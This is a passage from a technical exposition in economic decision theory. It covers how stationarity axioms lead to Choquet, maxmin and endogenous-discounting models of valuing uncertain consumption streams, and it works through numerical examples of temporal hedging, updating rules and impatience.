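Finally, let v(A) be the value of a stream that gives a lifetime utility of 1 if event A happens and 0 otherwise. If A and B cannot both happen, the equation gives v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B). So v is a probability, and I is the expected value under it.

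The same argument shows why Bastianello and Faro compare Strong Stationarity to the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. Suppose an agent prefers f to g, and a coin with known odds now decides whether the agent gets the chosen option or some third option h. Independence requires that the agent still prefer the lottery that contains f. Under Strong Stationarity, the agent gets both options, h first and f one period later, for a lifetime utility of u(h) + βu(f). This is 1 + β times a weighted average of the two utilities, with weights 1/(1 + β) and β/(1 + β). With β = 0.9, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47, the same as if a slightly biased coin gave h with probability 0.53 and f with probability 0.47.

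Mixing over time is more practical than mixing with a coin because it needs only payments at different dates. The usual framework for independence under ambiguity, due to Anscombe and Aumann, has agents choose among acts whose consequences are lotteries with known odds. But the standard objection to independence also applies to Strong Stationarity. In the Ellsberg paradox, mixing two ambiguous bets can remove the ambiguity, so the mixture may be more attractive than either bet alone. The tax cut has the same effect for the solar investor, but Strong Stationarity rules out a preference for the mixture over both of its parts.

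### Capacities and the Choquet integral

The natural fix is to allow mixing only where it cannot create a hedge. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, did this for lotteries by limiting independence to acts that are comonotonic with one another. Comonotonic Stationarity applies the same limit to mixing over time.

In both cases, a *capacity* replaces the probability. A capacity v assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and at least as much to an event as to any part of it. Unlike probabilities, the capacities of mutually exclusive events need not sum to the capacity of their union. A manager with no idea who will win might assign 0.4 to each party winning and still assign 1 to the event that one of them wins.

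Ordinary expectation makes little sense with such numbers, because the weights would sum to 0.8. The *Choquet integral* gets round this by building up the value from the bottom. The agent starts with the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and then adds each improvement on it, weighted by the capacity of the event in which the agent gets at least that improvement. If a takes the values x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ on events E₁ to Eₙ, then

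∫ a dv = xₙ + Σⱼ (xⱼ − xⱼ₊₁) v(E₁ or … or Eⱼ), with j running from 1 to n − 1.

When v is a probability, the integral is the ordinary expected value. In general, the weights depend on how the payoff a ranks the states. Two comonotonic payoffs rank the states in the same way, so the same weights apply to each of them and to their sum, and the integral of the sum equals the sum of the integrals. This equality can fail for payoffs that rank the states differently.

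Comonotonic Stationarity supplies exactly this limited form of addition. In the proof above, the equation I(a + b) = I(a) + I(b) now holds only when a and b are comonotonic, and an earlier theorem of Schmeidler's shows that I must then be a Choquet integral. Bastianello and Faro conclude that, given the basic axioms, an agent satisfies Comonotonic Stationarity if and only if the agent values streams by

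V = ∫ Σₜ βᵗ u(cₜ) dv.

They call this model *Choquet expected discounted utility*. The axioms involve only streams that are uncertain at no more than two dates, but the formula covers streams that are uncertain at any number of dates. The formula also implies a broader form of the stationarity axiom, which requires the inserted payoff to be comonotonic with every later payoff in both streams and all earlier payoffs to be certain.

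### The election example in numbers

Suppose u is linear, so that utility equals money, β = 0.9, and 2022 is date 0. After the postponement, solar gives a lifetime utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the Democrats win and 7 if the Republicans win. Carbon gives 0 if the Democrats win and 7 + 9 = 16 if the Republicans win.

With a probability of one half for each party, both investments are worth 8. With a capacity of 0.4 for each party, solar pays 7 whoever wins and 2 more if the Democrats win, so it is worth 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 7.8. Carbon pays 16 if the Republicans win and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. The manager now prefers solar, but was indifferent when the subsidy was due in 2022 and there was no tax cut.

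| Manager's beliefs | Solar before | Carbon before | Solar after | Carbon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 for each party | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Capacity 0.4 for each party | 4 | 4 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Capacity 0.6 for each party | 6 | 6 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

The difference of 1.4 is the value of the hedge. On its own, the tax cut is worth 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 to this manager, and the postponed subsidy is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. For the carbon investor, the combination is worth the sum of these, 6.4, because the tax cut and the subsidy are comonotonic. For the solar investor, it is worth 1.4 more. In general, the hedge adds the smaller discounted payoff multiplied by 1 − v(D) − v(R), the amount by which the two parties' capacities sum to less than 1. Here, this is 7 × 0.2 = 1.4.

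This also explains why the order of calculation now matters. A manager with a capacity of 0.4 who averaged over states at each date before discounting, as the standard model allows, would value both investments at 2.8 + 3.6 = 6.4, so the hedge would again have no value. The Choquet model requires the agent to add up utility over time within each state before averaging over states.

The hedge can reverse a strict preference. If the capacity is 0.38 for the Democrats and 0.42 for the Republicans, the manager at first prefers carbon, which is worth 4.2, to solar, which is worth 3.8. After the postponement, the manager prefers solar, which is now worth 7.76, to carbon, which is worth 6.72.

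A capacity of 0.6 for each party reverses the result, because the capacities now add up to more than 1. This manager values the guarantee less than the chance of 16 and chooses carbon. Comonotonic Stationarity permits both attitudes, even in the same person. Bastianello and Faro cite the *competence hypothesis* of Heath and Tversky, who found that people like to bet on uncertain events when they feel knowledgeable about them and avoid such bets otherwise. A manager who follows politics closely might choose not to hedge against the election but still hedge against the weather.

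### What Pessimistic Stationarity adds

Pessimistic Stationarity excludes the manager who doubles up. Bastianello and Faro prove that it yields the same formula with a *convex* capacity, which means that for all events A and B

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

The proof uses two bets, one that gives a lifetime utility of 1 if A happens and another that gives 1 if B happens. The first bet is as good as a certain v(A). The second bet can't hedge a certain amount but may hedge the first bet, so the two bets together must be at least as good as the second bet plus a certain v(A). The pair is therefore worth at least v(A) + v(B). It gives 2 if both events happen and 1 if only one does, so its Choquet integral is v(A or B) + v(A and B), and hence v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(A or B) + v(A and B). For the two parties, this reduces to v(D) + v(R) ≤ 1, so the value of the hedge can't be negative.

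This axiom is modeled on pessimism-independence, a similar one-way rule from work on lotteries, which Wakker (1990) proposed in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*.

A convex capacity v can also be interpreted through *maxmin expected utility*. The *core* of v is the set of all probabilities that give each event at least as much as its capacity, and the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value over the core. With a capacity of 0.4 for each party, the core contains every probability of a Democratic win between 0.4 and 0.6. Solar has its lowest expected value when that probability is 0.4, giving 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.8. Carbon has its lowest when the probability is 0.6, giving 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. Both figures are the same as before.

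The cautious manager in effect judges solar by a forecast that favours the Republicans and carbon by one that favours the Democrats. The hedge has value because the tax cut and the solar subsidy lose value under different forecasts, and only one forecast can apply to the whole stream.

### Kochov's axiom of Intertemporal Hedging

Kochov reached maxmin expected utility over time by another route, in *Time and No Lotteries*. Instead of extending stationarity as far as hedging allows, he kept the weak Path Stationarity and stated the taste for hedging as a separate axiom, *Intertemporal Hedging*:

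if (d, h, h, e) ∼ (d, g, g, e), then (d, g, h, e) ≿ (d, h, h, e).

If an agent is indifferent between getting h at two dates in a row and getting g at both, the axiom requires the agent to find g followed by h at least as good. Suppose h pays 10 if the Democrats win, g pays 10 if the Republicans win, and the discount factor is 0.9. A manager who values each arrangement at its lowest expected value over probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 values h twice, or g twice, at 0.4 × 19 = 7.6. The same manager values g followed by h at 9.4, because it pays 10 if the Republicans win and a discounted 9 if the Democrats win. With a single probability of one half, every arrangement is worth 9.5.

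Maxmin agents always satisfy the axiom. For h twice, the forecast that is worst at the first date is also worst at the second. For g and then h, the worst forecasts for the two dates may differ, and the agent must apply a single forecast to both, which can only raise the result. Kochov's theorem, in the form that Bastianello and Faro give it, establishes the converse. An agent who satisfies the basic axioms, Path Stationarity and Intertemporal Hedging must value streams by

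V = min E_P[ Σₜ βᵗ u(cₜ) ],

where the minimum runs over a unique closed and convex set of probabilities P. If the agent must always be indifferent between the mixed stream and the unmixed ones, the set shrinks to a single probability and the standard model returns.

Path Stationarity and Intertemporal Hedging correspond to two axioms from the theory without time. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who introduced maxmin expected utility in the 1980s, assumed *certainty independence*, under which mixing two acts with the same constant act by lottery never changes their ranking. They also assumed *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Path Stationarity replaces the constant act with a certain payment at the start, and Intertemporal Hedging replaces the lottery between two acts with payments at two dates.

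| Axioms over time | Counterpart for lotteries | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Stationarity | Independence | Discounted expected utility |
| Comonotonic Stationarity | Comonotonic independence | Choquet, any capacity |
| Pessimistic Stationarity | Pessimism-independence | Choquet, convex capacity |
| Path Stationarity and Intertemporal Hedging | Certainty independence and uncertainty aversion | Maxmin, any closed and convex set of probabilities |

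### Where the two routes disagree

Kochov's approach includes ambiguity aversion in the axioms. Comonotonic Stationarity does not require hedges to be good or bad, so the general Choquet model is the only one in the table that allows an agent either to seek hedges or to avoid them. Adding Intertemporal Hedging to Comonotonic Stationarity yields the convex Choquet model, as does Pessimistic Stationarity. One might therefore suspect that the convex Choquet and maxmin models differ only in presentation.

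In the election example they coincide, because any range of probabilities for a single event is the core of some convex capacity. With more states they can differ, as an urn from *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) can illustrate. The urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink, and the agent knows nothing else about the mixture. Red and yellow therefore have the same probability q, which is between 0 and ½, and blue and pink each have probability ½ − q.

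Consider two bets with comonotonic payoffs, one that pays 1 unless the ball is pink and another that pays 1 if the ball is blue. For a maxmin agent with linear u, the first bet is worth 0.5, since in the worst case there are 50 pink balls, and the second is worth 0, since there may be no blue balls. Now suppose the first bet pays this year and the second pays next year, with β = 0.9, and the agent learns the colour before the first payment. Together the bets are worth at least (½ + q) + 0.9(½ − q) = 0.95 + 0.1q, which is 0.95 in the worst case. This is almost twice what the two bets are worth when valued separately, because if there are many blue balls, there are also many pink ones, so a mixture that is bad for one bet is good for the other.

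This maxmin agent violates Comonotonic Stationarity. The agent is indifferent between the blue bet and nothing, and the "not pink" bet is comonotonic with both, yet the agent is no longer indifferent when the "not pink" bet is placed before each of them. The axiom therefore assumes more than its motivation suggests. It allows payoffs to hedge each other only by moving in opposite directions from state to state, but an agent who considers several probabilities can also hedge against being wrong about the probabilities. Path Stationarity doesn't make this assumption, which favours Kochov's approach for agents who dislike ambiguity. Only the Choquet model is available for agents who sometimes seek ambiguity.

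Both routes depend on time separability. Kochov acknowledges in *Stationary Cardinal Utility* that this limits his result, because an agent with a single probability may also want temporal hedges if the discount factor depends on consumption.

### Updating when the news comes in stages

In all these theorems, the agent chooses once, at date 0. If the agent can choose again as news arrives, the theory needs a rule for revising a capacity or a set of probabilities, and no rule preserves every property one might want. This is the main difficulty for models that give value to temporal hedges.

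*Dynamic consistency* requires the agent to stick to a plan. If the agent prefers one stream to another before learning whether an event happens, and the two pay the same if it doesn't, the agent should still prefer that stream after learning that the event has happened. *Consequentialism* requires that payoffs in states that can no longer happen not affect later choices. An agent with a single probability distribution who uses Bayes' rule satisfies both requirements.

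Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, show the conflict with another of Ellsberg's urns. It contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so dynamic consistency requires both preferences to survive. But with yellow excluded, "red or yellow" is the same bet as red, and "black or yellow" is the same bet as black, so consequentialism doesn't allow the agent to prefer red in one pair and black in the other.

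The conflict arises because the announcement removes a hedge. Yellow hedges black because the two colours always add up to 60 balls.

Each of the best-known rules for updating a capacity resolves the conflict in its own way. Suppose the agent thinks there are between 15 and 45 black balls and sets the capacity of each event to its lowest possible probability. Red then has a capacity of 1/3, black and yellow 1/6 each, "black or yellow" 2/3, and the other two pairs 1/2 each. Let A be what the agent has learned, here "not yellow", let Aᶜ be its opposite, and let E be a part of A. The rules give:

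| Rule | New capacity of E | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Shafer | [v(E or Aᶜ) − v(Aᶜ)] / [1 − v(Aᶜ)] | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Naive Bayes | v(E) / v(A) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Generalized Bayesian | v(E) / [v(E) + 1 − v(E or Aᶜ)] | 0.40 | 0.33 |

All three rules reduce to Bayes' rule when v is a probability, but here they disagree on which colour to bet on. The Dempster–Shafer rule gives the same answer as assuming 45 black balls, the mixture that makes the announcement most likely, while the naive Bayes rule gives the same answer as assuming 15. The generalized Bayesian rule updates every possible mixture and takes the lowest result for each colour. All three satisfy consequentialism, so each must violate dynamic consistency. The agent drops the preference for red under the Dempster–Shafer rule and the preference for "black or yellow" under the other two.

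This matters when news comes in stages. It does not affect the manager in the election example, who learns everything at once in 2022. In the urn of four colours, suppose a maxmin agent can have two bets, one paying 1 on blue at date 2 and the other paying 1 on yellow at date 3. Valued at date 2, with β = 0.9, together they are worth (½ − q) + 0.9q, or at least 0.45, so the agent would choose them over a certain 0.3 at date 2. At date 1, however, someone reveals whether the ball is from the pair red and blue or the pair yellow and pink. One bet is then lost, and the chance of winning the other may be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining bet is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent will want to swap it for the certain 0.3.

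So an agent who values the hedge at date 0 is sure to regret it at date 1. Such an agent can be exploited and may pay to avoid information.

### Possible replies

One reply is to restrict the set of probabilities so that the conflict can't arise. Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin agents are dynamically consistent if their set is *rectangular*, meaning that any of its forecasts for the first stage of news can be combined with any of its forecasts for what follows. The set in the four-colour urn is not rectangular, because the same q sets the odds of red against blue and of yellow against pink. Ceron and Vergopoulos propose that the agent enlarge it to the smallest rectangular set that contains it, in which red has probability q, yellow has probability q′, and the two are chosen independently.

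Enlarging the set restores consistency but removes the hedge's value. In the enlarged set, q can be ½ while q′ is 0, so there may be neither blue nor yellow balls. The pair of bets is then worth 0 from the start, and the agent never wants it, despite knowing that blue and yellow together make up exactly half the balls. Ceron and Vergopoulos defend the enlargement as a way to combine caution with consistency, while keeping what the agent knows separate from what the agent acts on. They also quote Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection that a sensible theory of updating should not be restricted to the cases where it gives the desired results. The enlarged set also depends on the order in which news arrives, so the same bets can be a good hedge under one schedule of announcements and worthless under another. In *Ambiguity and the Value of Late Resolution of Uncertainty*, Kochov (2026) similarly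 finds that learning about two sources of uncertainty at once can offer a hedge that disappears if the agent learns about one earlier and works backwards through the stages.

Others give up consequentialism, as Machina argued in 1989. An agent who chose the bets on blue and yellow as a pair can reasonably keep the blue bet after learning that the yellow bet is lost, because the lost bet was part of what made the plan a good one. *Updating Choquet valuation and discounting information arrivals* compares definitions of updating for a Choquet version of net present value. Only one is dynamically consistent when the agent discounts time, and it violates consequentialism. The drawback is that the agent has to remember what might have happened and keep taking it into account.

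A third group of theorists keeps consequentialism and weakens dynamic consistency. Asano and Kojima find two weaker versions of dynamic consistency, one leading to the Dempster–Shafer rule and the other to the naive Bayes rule. Dominiak and Lefort require consistency only for news about unambiguous events. In Siniscalchi's approach, the agent foresees each change of mind and chooses the best plan among those that will actually be carried out. Such an agent would take the pair of bets only if something, such as a binding contract, ruled out the later swap. Bastianello and Faro leave the question open for their own model, where Comonotonic Stationarity does not guarantee that the agent can value a stream by working backwards from the last date, as one can in the standard model.

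An experiment in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) suggests which requirement people are more willing to drop. In Rotterdam, 157 participants bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200 numbered cards. Of these, 66 were red, and the other 134 were blue and yellow in an unknown mixture that was the same for odd and even numbers. Participants first chose one colour to bet on if the number was odd and one if it was even. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even gave a known chance of 67 in 200, slightly better than the 66 in 200 for red. The experimenters then revealed whether the number was odd or even, which removed the hedge, and let participants choose again.

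An ambiguity-averse person who ignores what can no longer happen should hedge at first and switch to red after the announcement, while a dynamically consistent one should keep the original colour. About a third of participants were ambiguity averse. Most of this group violated dynamic consistency, and they did so about twice as often as they violated consequentialism. An earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, in which participants only imagined the announcement, gave a similar result.

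The test has weaknesses. Each participant saw only one of the two announcements, so the experimenters had to assume that the other would have led to the same choice. To test consequentialism, they compared choices after the announcement with bets on a separate bag, which participants may have viewed differently. The hedge was also across odd and even cards within one session rather than across dates. If the result also holds for hedges across time, many people will abandon such a hedge after the first piece of news unless they have committed to it beforehand.

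## Can a discount factor that depends on consumption create the same demand for hedges?

An agent who knows all the probabilities and averages over states in the ordinary way can want the same hedges as a Choquet or maxmin agent if the agent's preferences are not time-separable. Discounting the future more heavily when consuming more is enough to produce this demand.

### The Uzawa–Epstein model

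Hirofumi Uzawa introduced a discount factor that depends on consumption in 1968, for streams without uncertainty. Larry Epstein generalised the idea and extended it to uncertain streams in *Stationary cardinal utility and optimal growth under uncertainty* (1983). The agent values a stream by

V = E[ u(c₀) + b(c₀)u(c₁) + b(c₀)b(c₁)u(c₂) + … ],

where b(c) lies between 0 and 1. Consumption today affects the weight on every later date, which economists call *endogenous discounting*. If k is the lifetime utility of everything from tomorrow onwards, consuming x today and then continuing with k is worth u(x) + b(x)k. When b is the same for every x, this is the standard model.

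The formula follows from expected utility and Path Stationarity, and Kochov gives the general argument. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a future worth 5 for certain and a coin toss between futures worth 0 and 10. Path Stationarity requires the agent to remain indifferent when the same payoff x comes before both. The value of x followed by 5 must then be halfway between the values of x followed by 0 and x followed by 10. Since this holds for any futures and any odds, the value of x followed by a future worth k is a linear function of k, with intercept u(x) and slope b(x). The slope can vary with x unless preferences are also time separable.

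The slope b(x) is also the discount factor in the usual sense for an agent whose consumption stays close to x. If consumption is x at every date, the future looks the same from date 1 as from date 0. A little extra consumption at date 1 is therefore worth as much, seen from date 1, as the same extra at date 0 is worth, seen from date 0. Seen from date 0, the extra at date 1 is worth b(x) times as much as the extra at date 0.

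Period utility is harder to interpret. Kochov and Song cite Epstein's result that an agent's choices determine b exactly, but that one can add γ(1 − b) to u, for any constant γ, without changing any choice. This adds γ to the lifetime utility of every stream. If a high consumption level x\* and a low level x have u(x\*) = 1, u(x) = 0, b(x\*) = 0.90 and b(x) = 0.95, then consuming x\* forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10, and consuming x forever is worth 0. With γ = −30, u(x\*) becomes −2 and u(x) becomes −1.5, so the better level has the lower period utility. One therefore has to compare consuming each level forever to say which is better.

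### Does impatience rise or fall with consumption?

An agent has *increasing marginal impatience* if b is lower at the better of any two constant consumption levels, and *decreasing marginal impatience* if b is higher. In the example, impatience increases, since the discount rate is 5.3 percent at x and 11.1 percent at x\*.

Many models of growth and of open economies assume increasing impatience because it makes wealth settle at a particular level. Suppose an agent can borrow and lend at 8 percent without uncertainty. With a constant discount rate of 5.3 percent, the agent keeps accumulating wealth, and with a constant rate of 11.1 percent, the agent keeps running it down. If the discount rate is exactly 8 percent, the agent stays at their initial wealth. If impatience increases with consumption, an agent who starts at x saves, consumes more as wealth grows, and becomes less patient until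 the discount rate reaches 8 percent. An agent who starts at x\* spends down to the same level of wealth.

Obstfeld (1989), in *Intertemporal Dependence, Impatience, and Dynamics*, describes a world of small countries with constant discount rates. Either the most patient country eventually owns all the internationally traded wealth, or the long-run distribution is indeterminate. Temporary shocks also have permanent effects. After a temporary rise in the interest rate, an agent with a constant discount rate keeps the extra savings for good, whereas one with increasing impatience eventually returns to the old level of wealth. In response to a permanent tax, the agent with a constant discount rate cuts consumption permanently, while the agent with increasing impatience at first cuts it by more than the tax, builds up wealth, and returns to the original level of consumption.

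Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey showed in 1984 that increasing impatience can support a stable distribution of wealth in which several households own capital. In *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, Kochov and Song (2020) call this assumption a staple of growth theory since then. Like Lucas and Stokey, they interpret it roughly as diminishing returns to accumulating wealth.

None of this is evidence that people become less patient as they consume more. In *Closing Small Open Economy Models* (2003), Schmitt-Grohe and Uribe compared a model with an endogenous discount factor with several alternatives, such as an interest rate that rises with a country's debt, or costs of adjusting its portfolio. All of them produced almost identical business cycles, so the success of models with an endogenous discount factor can't show that their assumption about patience is true. The assumed effect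 is also modest. In Schmitt-Grohe and Uribe's program *mendoza91s_ss* (2001), for a variant in which households ignore how their own choices affect their discount factor, a 1 percent rise in the measure of consumption that determines the discount factor lowers it by about 0.11 percent. For the factor to fall from 0.95 to 0.90, that measure would have to rise by about 62 percent.

Introspection tends to favor the opposite assumption, that people become more patient as their consumption rises. Irving Fisher argued in 1930 that present needs may weigh more heavily on someone whose consumption is low. Obstfeld reports Koopmans' view that most economists would agree from their own experience. He also quotes a textbook in which Olivier Blanchard and Stanley Fischer warn students that Uzawa's model is "not recommended for general use". In a 2011 experiment by John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee, people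 in a happy mood were more patient, which Kochov and Song regard as loose support for decreasing impatience. The support is loose because the experimenters changed people's mood before the choice, not their consumption.

Milton Friedman objected in 1969 that decreasing impatience leads to disequilibrium. If b were 0.90 at x and 0.95 at x\*, an agent facing an interest rate of 8 percent would run down wealth when poor and accumulate it when rich, moving ever further from the point where the agent's discount rate equals the interest rate. Obstfeld also objects that decreasing impatience means more consumption today makes extra consumption tomorrow more valuable. This is plausible for habit-forming goods, but he thinks it unlikely for consumption in general, especially over short intervals.

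Obstfeld also finds some support for Fisher's intuition in the model. The rate at which an agent trades consumption today against consumption slightly later equals the discount rate only when consumption is steady. When consumption is rising towards its long-run level, the agent discounts more heavily than the current level alone would imply. A poor person with good prospects may therefore seem more impatient than b(x) suggests. This only partly answers Fisher, because the agent in the model must still be patient enough to save. Measured discount rates don't easily settle the matter, because they also reflect expected income.

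### Why increasing impatience makes hedges valuable

Suppose a single toss of a fair coin determines whether an agent consumes x\* or x at each of two dates. A future worth k follows, whatever the coin shows. In the *positively correlated* stream, heads gives x\* twice and tails gives x twice. In the *negatively correlated* stream, heads gives x\* and then x, and tails gives x and then x\*. Both streams give a 50% chance of x\* at each date.

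Write W(c) = u(c) + b(c)k for the value, seen from the second date, of consuming c there and then continuing with k. The values of the two streams are

positive: ½[u(x\*) + b(x\*)W(x\*)] + ½[u(x) + b(x)W(x)]

negative: ½[u(x\*) + b(x\*)W(x)] + ½[u(x) + b(x)W(x\*)].

The period utilities from the first date cancel when we subtract the first line from the second. What remains is the value of the hedge:

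½(b(x) − b(x\*)) × [u(x\*) + b(x\*)k − u(x) − b(x)k].

The expression in square brackets is W(x\*) − W(x), the gain from a good second date. The factor in front is half the difference between the weights the agent puts on that gain after a bad first date and after a good one. With increasing impatience, b(x) is larger than b(x\*), so the agent cares more about the second date after a bad first date. The negatively correlated stream provides a good second date only after a bad first one.

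With the numbers above and k = 10, W(x\*) is 1 + 0.90 × 10 = 10 and W(x) is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The positively correlated stream gives a lifetime utility of 1 + 0.90 × 10 = 10 after heads and 0.95 × 9.5 = 9.025 after tails, for an average of 9.5125. The negatively correlated stream gives 1 + 0.90 × 9.5 = 9.55 after heads and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 after tails, for an average of 9.525. The difference is 0.0125, which matches the formula: ½ × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125.

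Other discount factors give different results, again with k = 10:

| b(x\*) | b(x) | Positively correlated | Negatively correlated | Value of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 9.5125 | 9.525 | +0.0125 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.05 | 9.05 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 9.5375 | 9.50 | −0.0375 |

If the discount factor is constant, the hedge has no value to the agent, as in the standard model. If patience rises with consumption, the agent prefers high consumption at one date to coincide with high consumption at others, and would give something up to avoid the hedge.

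These signs depend on W(x\*) being larger than W(x), which does not always hold. In the first row, a good second date adds 1 in period utility but reduces the weight on everything afterwards, which subtracts 0.05k. The net gain is 0.5 when k = 10 and negative when k is above 20. The gain is always positive when k lies between the values of consuming x forever and x\* forever, here 0 and 10. Obstfeld imposes the general condition directly by requiring that more consumption at any date raise lifetime utility.

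This agent is still neutral towards risk in lifetime utility. It prefers the negatively correlated stream only because that stream's average lifetime utility is higher, not because its range is narrower (9.5 to 9.55 instead of 9.025 to 10). Rearranging the payoffs changes the average because consumption at one date now affects the value of consumption at the next. The same interaction makes wealth converge to a stable level in growth models, because as consumption rises, the agent gains less from extra consumption later and so has less reason to save. Economists who assume increasing impatience to get a stable level of wealth therefore also give their agents a preference for temporal hedging.

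The motive to hedge weakens as the two uncertain dates move apart. If ten periods of steady consumption separate them, each with a discount factor of 0.92, the value of the hedge falls to 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 percent, of its original size.

### From two dates to every date

The gain of 0.0125 is small because only two dates are uncertain. Suppose instead that a coin determines consumption at every date, forever. If a single toss decides all dates, the agent gets x\* forever or x forever, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If there is a fresh toss at each date, the value V satisfies

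V = ½[1 + 0.90V] + ½[0 + 0.95V],

because after each toss the agent faces the same prospect again. This gives V = 0.5/0.075 = 6.67, a third more than the single toss.

This value is a weighted average of what the two constant streams are worth, 10 and 0. The weights are proportional to 1 − b, which is 0.10 for x\* and 0.05 for x, so the good stream gets two thirds of the weight and the bad one a third. Under increasing impatience, better outcomes always get more weight than their probability, so fresh tosses beat a single toss. Under decreasing impatience they get less, so the single toss is better. For example, if the two discount factors are swapped, the single toss is worth 10 and the fresh tosses are still worth 6.67.

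Kochov and Song prove the general result that an agent with increasing marginal impatience is *correlation averse*. Such an agent prefers a fresh draw at each date to one draw for all dates, whatever the odds and the number of outcomes. The converse holds if the agent is never indifferent between two different outcomes received forever. They credit Epstein with first observing the connection in 1983, though without details, and use it to study how such agents behave in repeated games. The result doesn't depend on a taste for early or late news, because the agent averages lifetime utilities no matter when the coin is tossed.

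### Why a taste for hedging does not reveal ambiguity aversion

In the election example, a manager with a constant discount factor of 0.9 and a capacity of 0.4 for each party chose solar after the postponement. Now suppose the manager owns the firm, consumes what it pays, and firmly believes that each party wins with probability one half. Let u be linear, and let b be 0.95 after a year without a payment and 0.90 after a year with a payment of 7. Suppose also that no payments follow the 2023 subsidy.

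Solar then gives 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 if the Democrats win and 7 if the Republicans win, so it is worth 8.25. Carbon gives nothing if the Democrats win and 7 + 0.90 × 10 = 16 if the Republicans win, so it is worth 8. This manager, too, was indifferent before the postponement and chooses solar afterwards, but is not averse to ambiguity.

The size of the preference for solar could hint at whether ambiguity aversion or a changing discount factor causes it. The ambiguity-averse manager valued solar at 1.4 more than carbon. Impatience alone could produce the same preference only if the discount factor were 0.28 higher after the bad year, a far larger gap than is typical in the open-economy models. But capacities are no easier to observe than discount factors, and a less ambiguity-averse manager would show a smaller preference.

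A manager who is indifferent to hedging may still be ambiguity averse. If the capacity of each party is 0.49 and the discount factor is 0.90 after the bad year and about 0.929 after the good one, both investments are worth 7.98. The manager's ambiguity aversion makes the hedge more attractive, but decreasing impatience makes it less attractive by the same amount.

We therefore can't tell from a single preference for or against a hedge what causes it. Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2019), in *Ambiguity and endogenous discounting*, accept that both theories predict a dislike of positive correlation over time, and look for a kind of correlation that only ambiguity-averse agents dislike. They do this by making the order of the payoffs uncertain while keeping the payoffs themselves fixed.

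## When does stationarity separate attitudes to time from attitudes to uncertainty?

Finding a correlation that only ambiguity-averse agents dislike first requires knowing which agents stationarity allows. Kochov worked this out in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, a 2015 draft marked "preliminary and incomplete", and Bommier and colleagues published a later version in 2019. Without assuming expected utility, both versions derive a discount factor that varies with consumption, and a further step about ambiguity aversion yields maxmin beliefs. The draft's main axiom extends Path Stationarity, which allows only a sure payoff to be added at the front of a stream, to streams that are uncertain at any number of dates.

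### Time first or states first

Kochov turns the axiom into a test on two functions. The *time aggregator* φ gives the lifetime utility φ(x, k) of consuming x today and then having a future worth k. The certainty equivalent I gives the sure worth I(ξ) that the agent finds exactly as good as ξ, a future whose worth depends on the state.

There are two ways to value a certain payoff x followed by the uncertain future ξ. The agent can combine x with the future in each state and then apply I across states, or first replace the future by its certainty equivalent and then combine that with x. Kochov proves that a preference is stationary exactly when the two always agree:

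I(φ(x, ξ)) = φ(x, I(ξ)).

To see why, suppose the agent finds a certain future as good as the uncertain one, so that both are worth I(ξ). Putting x in front makes the certain future worth φ(x, I(ξ)) and the uncertain one worth I(φ(x, ξ)). Stationarity requires the agent to remain indifferent, so these two values must be equal. Conversely, if they are always equal, putting x in front of two futures can't change how the agent ranks them, because φ rises with the worth of the future.

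Expected utility with endogenous discounting meets the condition because φ(x, k) = u(x) + b(x)k is linear in k, so E[u(x) + b(x)ξ] = u(x) + b(x)E[ξ]. Maxmin also meets it, because adding the same amount in every state and multiplying by a positive number don't change which probability distribution gives the lowest expected value. The lowest expected value of u(x) + b(x)ξ is therefore u(x) plus b(x) times the lowest expected value of ξ.

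An exponential certainty equivalent fails. It has the form

I(ξ) = −θ ln E[e^(−ξ/θ)],

where a smaller θ means more caution. Stanca lists it among the standard forms of recursive utility, under the name of Hansen–Sargent multiplier preferences. Suppose that today's payoff has a utility of 1, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that the future is worth 10 or 0 depending on a coin toss. The maxmin agent in the table doesn't trust the coin and considers every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6.

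| Agent | Time first, then states | States first, then time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, even odds | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Maxmin, probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Exponential, even odds, θ = 5 | 3.70 | 3.55 |

Adding a sure amount k to a gamble raises the exponential agent's certainty equivalent by k, as it does for the other two agents: I(ξ + k) = I(ξ) + k. The exponential agent fails the test because its certainty equivalent does not scale in proportion to the gamble. Discounting shrinks the gamble from 10 or 0 to 9 or 0, and this agent is less cautious about small gambles than about large ones. The certainty equivalent therefore falls only from 2.83 to 2.70, but passing the test requires a fall to 0.9 × 2.83 = 2.55.

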